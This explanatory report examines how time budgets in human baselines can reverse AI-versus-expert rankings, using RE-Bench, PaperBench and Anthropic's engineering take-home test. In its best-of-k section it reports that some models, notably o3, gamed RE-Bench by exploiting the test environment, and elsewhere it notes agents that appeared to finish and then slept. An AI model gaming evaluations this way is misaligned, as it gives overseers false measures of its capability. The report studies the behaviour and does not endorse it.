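# Time budgets in human baselines and reversals of AI-versus-expert rankings

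## Human baselines, time budgets and how a ranking can reverse

Evaluators often measure an AI system by giving it the same task as human experts and comparing the scores. The time each side is allowed can determine which scores higher. The best-known case comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. It compared experts with AI agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. On METR's 2024 research-engineering tasks, agents scored higher at two hours and experts scored higher at eight. In July 2026, METR still described agents as ahead of people at low budgets and behind them at high ones, but expected this to change at some point.

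### What a human baseline is for, and why most are short

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task an AI system attempts, used for comparison. Without one, the AI system's score is hard to interpret. An agent that cuts a program's running time by 30% may have done well or badly, depending on what a competent engineer would have achieved. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave this as their reason for timing people. They added that many AI developers have committed to basing their safety measures on the results of specific capability tests.

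Evaluators can measure how long people take to reach a target score, or what score they reach in a fixed time. Kwa and colleagues did both. On most of their longer software tasks, people worked towards a target score, and the result was the time they took. On the research-engineering tasks, people had eight hours and were told to score as high as they could.

Baselines of either sort are uncommon. METR noted in July 2026 that most benchmarks of AI research ability report no human baseline, or only a score at eight or 40 hours. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, has a human baseline with two people per task and a soft limit of four hours. The participants could use an AI coding assistant, so their scores measure human performance with AI help.

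Much of the scarcity is due to wages, which rise in proportion to the time limit. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, has no controlled human baseline. Its appendix estimates that one would cost $4,950: 110 tasks of about three hours, at $15 an hour, with one annotator per task. Specialists cost far more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose machine-learning experiments, valued its experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, having three people each spend eight hours on each of 20 tasks would cost about $57,000, and 40 hours would cost about $286,000. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), David Rein of METR recalled that the baselines for METR's main task set cost somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said that tasks lasting weeks or months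 would get "pretty expensive".

One person per task is too few for a human baseline because people differ too much. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make some repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what conditions they worked under.

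How evaluators pay also affects human baselines. Kwa and colleagues paid for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for success and speed, so a contractor who got stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on. They then averaged the times of successful attempts only, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. A task writer for METR makes the same criticism in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, and adds that the eight-hour mark acted as a cut-off in most cases.

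### Five quantities that go by the name of time budget

A time budget is the amount of working time a person or an AI system may use on a task. In practice, evaluators use the term for at least five different measurements, which can differ widely for the same piece of work.

Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, is all the time between start and finish, including any time spent waiting. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. The agent submitted about 150 training jobs to a shared computer cluster, one at a time, and stopped until each job had finished. The ten weeks therefore include the time it spent waiting for those jobs.

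Hours actively worked exclude time spent waiting. *Think Fast* (2026) used this measure, recording its human solvers' "active time" on each problem. The difference between active and elapsed time matters less for a puzzle than for research. A scientist who starts a training run at six in the evening and reads the result at nine the next morning has used 15 hours of elapsed time but perhaps half an hour of active time.

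Some evaluators count unattended computing time separately. Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts and models the same two limits, 40 hours of use on a graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time, and each attempt ended when either ran out. Time spent thinking while the processor was idle did not count toward the 40 hours. Within the 120 hours, an agent could therefore generate any amount of text between experiments, and an expert could think about a result overnight.

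For AI models, the usual substitute for a time limit is a token budget, a cap on the number of word fragments, called tokens, that a model may read and write during a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, likened a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. To compare published tests, they had to convert limits on turns and hours into tokens, which they did using their own runs. A limit of 3.3 hours on one set of command-line tasks came to about 7.3 million tokens. The conversion depends on the task. *Timely Machine* (2026) explains that a model that only writes text takes time in proportion to its tokens, but an agent's total time also includes the time it spends waiting for tools at each step. A search query or a training run can take minutes and add hardly any tokens.

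METR prefers to measure budgets in money because it puts wages, tokens and experiments on one scale. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the largest budget in money at which an agent still does at least as well as people. The choice of scale has large effects. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, both sides had equal processor hours, but an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, about 32 times the $282 cost of an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model.

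### Score curves and the crossing point

A score curve plots the score a person or agent has reached against the time or money spent so far. In a review of capability metrics, METR writes s_A(x) for the agent's score at budget x and s_H(x) for the human's. The agent is ahead at x if s_A(x) > s_H(x). The ranking is the same at every budget only if the two curves never cross. If they do, the budget at which they meet is the crossing point.

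A ranking reversal occurs when changing only the time budget changes who scores higher. If a four-hour test with graduate students and a 40-hour test with professors produced opposite winners, that would not count, because either the people or the hours could have caused the difference.

Suppose an agent's score after t hours is 0.5(1 − e^(−t)), which rises quickly and then levels off just under 0.5. A human spends the first hour reading and setting up, scores nothing, and then gains 0.08 an hour, so the human's score is 0.08(t − 1) for t ≥ 1.

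| Hours | Agent (invented) | Human (invented) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 | Agent |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.08 | Agent |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.24 | Agent |
| 7.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Level |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.56 | Human |

The scores cross where the two expressions are equal. By the seventh hour e^(−t) is below 0.001, so the agent's score is almost exactly 0.5 and the equation reduces to 0.08(t − 1) = 0.5, which gives 7.25 hours. Including the exponential term lowers this very slightly. The agent's lead is largest at about 1.8 hours, when it is 0.35, so a two-hour test would measure the agent near its greatest advantage over the human.

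Some evidence supports the slow human start in the example. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The flat stretch of the agent's curve, where more time brings almost no improvement, is called a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining improvement by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it and converting the difference into a gain per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a gain under one percentage point as weak remaining growth. By that rule, the invented agent doesn't reach its plateau until a little after ten hours, although most people looking at the graph would call it flat by hour four or five.

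A plateau may also come from the test itself. McFadyen and colleagues point to limits on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long contexts, any of which can flatten a curve while the model could still make progress. A test can also stop too soon, while the curve is still rising. *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats a score taken at that point as a lower bound on what the model can do.

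Small changes to the curves can move the crossing point a long way. If the invented agent levelled off at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the curves would meet at about 8.5 hours, and the agent would win the eight-hour test by 0.60 to 0.56. METR warns more generally that the crossing point is unstable where the two curves have similar slopes. With two or three people per task, an evaluator may know that a reversal happens but only roughly when.

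Plotting scores against dollars instead of hours does not change how long the human needs to catch up in this example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the human costs $100 an hour and the agent $10. For $200, the human works two hours and scores 0.08, while the agent runs for 20 hours and scores 0.50. The curves meet at $725, which buys the same 7.25 human hours as before, because the agent stopped improving long before that point. An agent that was still improving would gain a great deal from the switch to dollars.

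### One long attempt, or several with different limits

An evaluator can draw a score curve from a single 40-hour attempt by recording the best score so far at hours 2, 8 and 40, or can run separate attempts and announce a different time limit for each. According to METR's review, the two methods are comparable only if what happens at each moment depends on what has already happened, not on expectations about the future.

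People plan their work around the time they have. An engineer with two hours might speed up the slowest part of a program and submit it. With a week, the same engineer might spend the first day building tools to measure the program and have nothing to submit after two hours. Scoring the week-long attempt at that point would badly understate what the engineer can do in two hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn's experts behaved a little like this. The strongest of them used their first experiments to measure how much results varied by chance between identical runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that. This is sensible with 40 hours of processor time but doubtful with two. The curves in that test come from attempts with the full limit, so an expert's score at hour five is probably lower than what the same expert would achieve if told to finish in five hours.

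METR recommends that evaluators tell both people and agents their budget and the scoring rule, but says the size of the effect is unclear. Testing each time limit separately costs more than the snapshot method because each limit needs a participant who hasn't seen the task. Limits of 2, 8 and 40 hours require three participants and 50 paid hours, while the snapshot method requires one participant and 40 paid hours.

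Agents can also use much less of a budget than they are allowed. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised the limit on web searches from 30 to 100 per question for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the average number it made rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. When they showed the agent its remaining budget after each step, it answered 12.8% of questions correctly with a limit of ten searches, about the same as with a limit of 100 and no display. METR researchers writing on the blog of joelbkr report a similar pattern in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. On a test that allows ten hours for improving a language model, several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, so a score labelled "ten hours" can reflect much less work.

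Newer models vary in how they respond to a stated duration. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set period, rather than capping their time. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra ran 12.1 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. For the same 16-fold increase, Fable's trend implies a run about 8.5 times as long on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve, but only about 1.6 times as long on other tasks. Agents that run for the full period may not work throughout it. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

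## Research-engineering tasks at two hours and at eight hours

RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of research-engineering tasks, has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, each of which METR rates at eight hours of human work. One task supplies a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model a little further) and asks for a faster version that produces the same model. Another asks for a program that gets a language model to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust. The tasks have no single right answer, so a participant with a working solution can keep looking for a better one until the time runs out.

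With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts, according to *Technical Performance*, a review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. By eight hours the experts were ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The four-to-one ratio probably makes the early lead look larger than it was. If most people have barely begun to score after two hours, even a modest agent score will be several times theirs. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests the replication of research papers, later also found that agents led early and humans led late.

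*BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, puts the agents' average on RE-Bench at 29 million input tokens. That figure counts everything a model reads, including its own earlier work each time it rereads it.

### Dividing a long budget into short attempts

An agent with 32 hours can split them into several attempts. Under best-of-k, it makes k separate attempts, each starting from scratch, and keeps only the one with the highest score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the company's tests for severe risks, uses this method on RE-Bench. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 two-hour attempts, or 32 hours in total, on each of five tasks, leaving out the two that need internet access. To estimate the uncertainty, it ran 24 attempts per task, repeatedly drew 16 at random and recorded the highest score in each draw.

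The benefit of best-of-k is easiest to see when an attempt either succeeds or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt reaches a target score with probability 0.2. It fails with probability 0.8, so if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability 0.8^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.8^k.

With four attempts this is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59, and with sixteen it is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. An agent that usually fails in two hours would almost always succeed in 32 hours, without getting any better at using a long stretch of time.

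The formula depends heavily on the attempts being independent, but attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, such as misreading the instructions or never thinking of the technique the task requires. The table compares three invented agents that each succeed on 20% of single attempts, averaged over many tasks. The first has a 0.2 chance of success on every task. The second can never solve half the tasks and has a 0.4 chance on each of the others. The third always solves one task in five and never solves the rest.

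| Attempts per task | Same chance on every task | Half the tasks impossible | Four-fifths impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Real agents seem to fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks from METR's wider collection that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a single attempt at each task passes 50% of them overall. Four attempts pass about 65%, and further attempts can't raise that above 67% because GPT-5 always fails the remaining third. If every task instead had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would pass 94%.

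The ceiling is a little less certain than it looks, because METR typically runs each task only six to eight times. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each run would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, so GPT-5 might solve some of the tasks it "always" failed if it had a hundred attempts.

### Choosing the best attempt

Best-of-k also needs a quick way to identify the best attempt. For the fine-tuning script this is easy, since a computer can run each version and time it. Without any score, the agent would have to pick an attempt at random, and its chance of success would stay at 0.2 however many it made. If an expert needed an hour to judge each attempt, judging sixteen would take sixteen hours, twice as long as the expert would spend doing the eight-hour task.

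One RE-Bench task, the Scaling Law Experiment, hides the score from the agent. Google DeepMind used the average score across attempts on this task instead of the maximum, because the agent could not have known which attempt to submit. In its review of capability metrics, METR quotes a similar finding from a 2024 paper on repeated sampling by Bradley Brown and colleagues, that common substitutes for an automatic check, such as majority voting, stop improving after several hundred samples.

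Even a score that is easy to obtain can mislead, because the highest result is often partly luck. If sixteen attempts are equally good and their scores contain normally distributed random error, the highest score will be about 1.8 standard deviations too high on average. Measuring that attempt again corrects this.

Cheating is harder to correct for. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts METR's finding that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often scored on RE-Bench by exploiting the test environment instead of doing the intended work. Keeping only the highest score from several attempts favours cheating. If a model cheats on one attempt in ten, a set of sixteen attempts has an 81% chance of including at least one cheat, which may well have the top score. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which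 several people review before it publishes results.

### Whether a divided budget is the same eight hours

Four two-hour attempts by an agent take as many working hours as one eight-hour attempt by an expert. But letting the agent split its time this way can change who wins, depending on how much its scores vary. In the invented example from the previous section, the agent scored 0.43 after two hours and 0.50 after eight, and the human scored 0.56 after eight. If the agent's two-hour scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of four will average about 0.59, enough to beat the human. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the best of four will average 0.53, and the human will still win.

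People would gain much less from the same arrangement. An evaluator could hire four experts for two hours each and keep the best result, but each would spend much of that time reading the instructions and setting up. An expert working for eight hours does this only once and can learn from early failures. The agent's separate attempts share no information, but they can run in parallel and finish within two hours.

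The 32-hour human score in the 2024 comparison is probably also a composite of several people's work, because the human attempts on these tasks lasted about eight hours. If so, the two-to-one human lead is weak evidence of what one expert would achieve in 32 hours.

METR regards best-of-k as one legitimate way to get the most out of an agent. That is reasonable for measuring what an agent can achieve within a given budget, since a company that wants a faster script has no reason to care which attempt produced it. Best-of-k is weaker evidence that an agent can sustain eight hours of research. In defining long tasks, METR similarly treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone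 who knows what has already been tried.

### Scores of later models

The 2024 agents rarely matched an eight-hour human score in a single attempt. Kwa and colleagues explain that when METR converts RE-Bench scores into passes and failures, it sets each task's pass mark at the average score of human attempts lasting seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass rates, calculated from METR's published run logs, of 1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 9% for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of 2024.

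The table gives the pass rates of some later models, with the month in which METR added each one to its time-horizon results.

| Model | Added by METR | Attempts at or above the eight-hour human average |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 25% |
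| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% |

Since the pass mark is an average, a typical expert would pass about half the time. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.5 was roughly level with the experts at the end of 2025, and Opus 4.6 was well ahead of them two months later. OpenAI's models of the same period were still behind the experts.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) breaks down the change between the two Claude models by task. On a task to train a small chat model with reinforcement learning, the pass rate rose from 0% to 100%. It rose from 25% to 100% on the Rust task, from 25% to 86% on the scaling-law task, and from 50% to 100% on a task to repair a model's embedding. Opus 4.5 already passed the one remaining task every time.

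These figures cover five of the seven tasks, because METR's current collection doesn't include the other two. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced that collection, says that METR generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. On these five, Opus 4.5 averages 40%, well below the 62% in the table, which probably includes runs on the older set of seven. The improvement from one model to the next was therefore larger than the table suggests.

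A jump that large could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training, since all five are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR considers the scores legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation tasks. METR also estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. This estimate falls from about 12 hours to just over seven when METR leaves out the public tasks, mostly because RE-Bench is excluded.

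Google DeepMind's results also show large gains, but on a different scale, where a score of 1 means matching a human-written solution, with no fixed time limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 for that model in Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On the fine-tuning script, the newer model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution takes 94. Google DeepMind still placed the model's average below the level that would trigger an alert about automated AI research.

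Gemini 3 Pro's ranking against human experts depends on the scoring method. In METR's runs, it reached the eight-hour human average on only 35% of its attempts, which would put it behind a typical expert. In Google DeepMind's tests, with sixteen attempts per task, its average score was slightly above that of the human-written solution. Both results can be correct, because METR scored single attempts while Google DeepMind's result mostly reflects the best of sixteen.

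Experts no longer lead at eight hours on RE-Bench. The evidence is strongest for Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger models. However, this evidence covers only five tasks and compares the agent with the average expert, so the best experts may still score higher. METR doesn't report how long each agent attempt took, but it says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so Opus 4.6 probably used less than eight hours.

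METR cited RE-Bench's 2024 results and PaperBench's 2025 results to support its July 2026 view that agents lead only at low time budgets. The newer RE-Bench scores do not fit that view at eight hours, but they do not show whether experts given 32 hours would move ahead again.

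## Replicating research papers over 48 hours

The human attempts on RE-Bench lasted about eight hours. *PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in April 2025, includes human attempts of up to 48 hours at a larger task, replicating a published machine-learning paper from scratch. The ranking of AI and humans reversed here too, but only after about 24 hours.

### How PaperBench scores a replication

The benchmark uses 20 highly rated papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An agent or a person receives a paper, with some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code for its experiments and a script that runs everything. Participants may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code. OpenAI then runs the script on a fresh machine so that participants can't earn credit for results they typed by hand.

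For each paper, OpenAI and one of the original authors wrote a rubric in the form of a tree. The broad goal at the top divides into narrower ones until each branch ends in a single requirement that a grader can pass or fail. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements. Each item in the tree has a weight relative to its neighbours, and the score of a goal is the weighted average of the items below it:

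score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a rubric has two branches, writing the code and matching the paper's results, with invented weights of 3 and 1. An agent that meets 80% of the code branch but matches none of the paper's results scores (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.6, or 60%.

The total of 8,316 requirements is a slightly misleading measure of the benchmark's breadth. One paper on physics-informed neural networks accounts for 1,963 of them and another for only 69, but each paper counts equally in the final average.

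Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so OpenAI's *PaperBench* used a language model, o3-mini, at about $66 per attempt. Its F1 score against human graders' decisions was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement and random guessing gets about 0.5. The score was only 0.72 on requirements about code.

### The human study

OpenAI recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and screened them with a technical test. They worked on four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. OpenAI assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about replicating.

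Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, OpenAI graded the three attempts at each paper and extended only the best one. Participants logged their hours on a timesheet, including time when their machine ran experiments unattended. Someone who left a ten-hour training run going on each of two nights would have had 28 of the 48 hours for everything else. But participants could think about the problem between sessions without that time counting toward the 48 hours.

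OpenAI ran its o1 model three times on each paper, for 36 hours each time, and graded the work it had saved after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. o1 scored higher than people early on, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were still reading the paper, and passed o1's after 24 hours. On one of the four papers, the human attempt ended at 24 hours. On the other three, people reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

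*PaperBench* also breaks the scores down by type of requirement. The figures for o1 cover all 20 papers and the human figures cover only three, so the comparison is approximate.

| Requirement | o1, 12 hours | o1, 36 hours | Best of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code appears correct | 43.3% | 42.4% | 72.4% |
| Code ran as required | 4.5% | 7.4% | 20.4% |
| Results match the paper | 0.0% | 1.4% | 8.9% |

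People scored higher than o1 at writing code, running it and matching results, but they matched fewer than a tenth of the results. The extra 24 hours didn't raise o1's score for writing code. Its small gains came from running the code and matching results, which take longer because each experiment has to finish before anyone can correct it.

### The effect of extending only the best human attempt

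The human score comes from the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average of three runs, which favours the humans. The published scores of individual runs allow a rough estimate of how much. In its 12-hour runs on all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4%. Taking its best run on each paper gives 29.8%, which is 5.4 percentage points higher. If the increase were the same on the three papers in the human comparison, o1 would score about 32%, and the humans would still lead by about nine points.

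The other way to make the comparison fairer is to estimate what an average participant would have scored. Nobody can calculate this directly, because two of the three attempts at each paper stopped after a week. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The best human attempts led o1 by 14.8 points, so the average participant would have tied with o1 only if the standard deviation between people were about 17 points. That would be a wide spread among people who had all passed the same test, so the average participant probably beat o1 too, though by less than the published figures suggest.

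Choosing after one week could also have lowered the human score. A participant who spent the first week preparing data and building tools might have ranked last of the three when OpenAI graded the attempts but first by hour 48.

Selecting the best human attempt does not weaken o1's early lead. The human curve appears to follow the best attempt at each paper, so in the first hours o1's average was higher than the best score among three people.

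### Other differences between the two sides

The agent had 36 hours and people had 48, but the difference probably matters little. Tripling o1's time from 12 to 36 hours raised its average on all 20 papers from 24.4% to 26.0%. At that rate, about 3.4 points per tenfold increase in time, another 12 hours would add about 0.4 points.

The experts could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, while o1 worked alone. Without that help, the experts might have taken longer to overtake o1 or might not have done so within 48 hours.

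Four of the human attempts ran on an Nvidia A100, a faster graphics processor than the A10 that o1 and the other participants used. *PaperBench* says the effect on scores should be insignificant because every submission ran on an A10 for grading. But unattended experiments counted towards the 48 hours, so a participant with the faster processor could fit in more training runs. This could matter if any of the four was among the attempts that OpenAI extended.

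A more serious limitation is that the final comparison covers only three papers, which participants took on partly because the papers suited them. These papers don't seem to have been unusually easy or hard for o1, which scored 26.6% on them and 26.0% on the full set, but they may have been easier for these participants than randomly chosen ones.

None of these differences is large enough to explain the human lead by itself. Together they could reduce it considerably, and they make the time at which the lead changed less certain than the change itself.

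### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and rules for when to stop. OpenAI's main tests used a simple one called BasicAgent, which let a model work for up to 12 hours or stop at any point before then. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, either because it treated the replication as complete or because it had met a problem it couldn't solve.

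OpenAI then built IterativeAgent, which removes the option to finish early and tells the model at each turn to take only the next step.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent reversed the ranking of the two best models and raised o1's score by 11.2 points, which is about three-quarters the size of the human lead on the three papers. OpenAI used IterativeAgent for the comparison with people, and o1 would probably have fallen behind much sooner with BasicAgent.

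Because IterativeAgent changed both the stopping rule and the instructions, the results don't show how much each contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom stopped early, so the new rule could help it little, and the new instructions are the more likely cause of its lower score. OpenAI suspected that the instructions suited its own models better, and thought Claude might outscore o1 if BasicAgent were changed only to prevent early stopping.

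Newer models gain much less from the switch to IterativeAgent, which keeps them working longer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran both scaffolds with a 24-hour limit. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 19.3% with BasicAgent and 20.6% with IterativeAgent. The Chinese model GLM-5 scored 22.6% and 22.4%, although the average cost per paper rose from about $5 to $55.

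A different scaffold, Chen and colleagues' AiScientist, did help. Its specialised agents record their plans, experiments and failures in shared files. It scored 30.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 33.7% with GLM-5. Removing the shared files lowered the score by 6.4 points, with most of the loss in later rounds of improvement. Missing records may also help explain why o1 levelled off so early. OpenAI's scaffolds deleted old messages when the model's context window filled up, so during a long run o1 could lose the record of what it had already tried.

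### Scores from 2026

No 2026 score is strictly comparable with the human 41.4%. The most comparable are those of Chen and colleagues, who graded every type of requirement on all 20 papers. Their best result was 33.7%, about eight points below the human score. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 29.5%. However, these agents had 24 hours, the human score covers three papers, and the grader was GPT-5.4 instead of o3-mini. A stricter or more lenient grader could easily change a score by several points. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

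OpenAI's later results don't settle the matter. *GPT-5.2-Codex*, a safety report from December 2025, reports that the model, without web browsing, scored higher than its predecessors on ten of the papers, but it gives no human score for that set. Two months later, *GPT-5.3-Codex* dropped PaperBench from OpenAI's tests of whether a model could speed up AI research.

Scores are much higher on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only whether the code appears correct, without running it. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a comparison labeled "PaperBench", with a note that the scores are for Code-Dev. Each run had up to 12 hours and was graded by Claude Opus 4.6. The human score on requirements for correct code is 72.4%.

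| Participant | Requirements graded | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three people | All | 48 hours | 41.4% |
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | All | 24 hours | 33.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | All | 24 hours | 29.5% |
| Best of three people | Code only | 48 hours | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Code only | 12 hours | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code only | 12 hours | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Code only | 12 hours | 88.8% |
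| Claude Opus 4.8 | Code only | 12 hours | 80.3% |

The two human scores are easy to confuse. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 72.4% as the human replication score, but that is the score for code alone. The comparison with people is otherwise sound, because it uses the same three papers and the same type of requirement. The DeepCode system scored 75.9%, slightly above the best of three people. *DeepRepro* (2026), a later system that costs about $10 to $12.50 per paper, also beat the human score on the papers that it and the people both attempted.

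People had to run their experiments as well as write the code, while Code-Dev agents could spend all their time on code. This made no difference to o1, which scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 43.3% on the code requirements of the full benchmark. It probably mattered more for people, whose experiments used up hours they could have spent programming, but it is unlikely to fully explain a 20-point lead in a quarter of the time. The best models of 2026 are very likely better than these experts at writing the code for a replication, even at 48 hours.

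Code-Dev scores predict scores on the full benchmark poorly. For o1, the correlation between the two was 0.48, so one score accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. *PaperBench* gives a fitted line in which the full score equals 0.45 times the Code-Dev score plus 0.05. For Qwen3.8-Max, this line predicts a full score of about 47%, above the human score of 41.4%. But the line was fitted to a much weaker model's results, and the two scores are only loosely related, so the true figure could be well above or below 47%.

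There is better evidence that the early plateau was specific to the agents of that time. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* describes a run in which the model worked on one paper for about 125 hours. It started with no code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tested 18 ideas of its own and improved on the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test. The paper was not part of PaperBench and no people attempted it under the same conditions, so the run can't show whether AI or people would lead at 48 hours.

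## A hiring test for engineers with two hours, four hours or no limit

The human score in PaperBench came from the best of three people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a take-home test on which the human record comes from about 1,000 people. They were applying for jobs as performance engineers, who make software run faster on AI chips. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, described its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026). New Claude models caught up with the applicants first at four hours and then at two, but the best person with no time limit was still well ahead of every Claude model Anthropic had tried.

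### Why the task rewards long work

Applicants receive a slow program for a simulated chip and rewrite it to run in fewer clock cycles. Baidya describes the program in *Anthropic's Kernel Optimization Challenge, Part 1* as 256 "walkers" moving down a tree of 2,047 numbers that branches in two at every step. In each of 16 rounds, every walker reads the number at its position, scrambles it with a number of its own, and goes left or right depending on whether the result is even or odd. A walker that passes the bottom of the tree returns to the top.

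The chip can carry out up to 23 operations in one cycle, some of them on eight numbers at once, but only if the program specifies which ones to run together. The starting program does roughly one operation at a time and takes 147,734 cycles. Packing more operations into each cycle eliminates most of those cycles.

Further progress is harder because the chip can read only two numbers from memory per cycle. The walkers make 256 × 16 = 4,096 reads, so reading alone takes at least 2,048 cycles.

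To get below 2,048 cycles, a program has to avoid reads. All the walkers start at the top of the tree, so the first round needs only one number instead of 256. The second round needs two and the third needs four. The program can read these numbers once, keep them, and use other parts of the chip to select the right one for each walker. Because the tree has eleven levels, the walkers return to the top after eleven rounds and pass through the upper levels again. The top four levels account for eight of the 16 rounds, so avoiding reads there cuts the minimum reading time to about 1,024 cycles.

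Picking one of two numbers takes one selection, but picking one of eight takes seven, and the scrambling needs some of the same parts of the chip. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* (2026) explains that a solver has to balance the different kinds of operation in almost every cycle, and that the number of possible arrangements is vast. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* (2026) reports reaching about 1,800 cycles with the easier changes. Getting to 1,158 took stored copies of the top four levels, algebraic shortcuts in the scrambling and a program to schedule the operations.

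According to Hume, the strongest entries from people who ignored the time limit included small but complete compilers, which arrange the operations automatically. A compiler saves no cycles until it works, so it is a poor choice for a two-hour attempt.

### From four hours to two

Anthropic began using the test in early 2024, with a four-hour limit. Applicants could use AI tools, as they would at work. Hume expected a long problem to be hard for AI to finish alone. About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half.

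By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the human solutions from the four-hour test.

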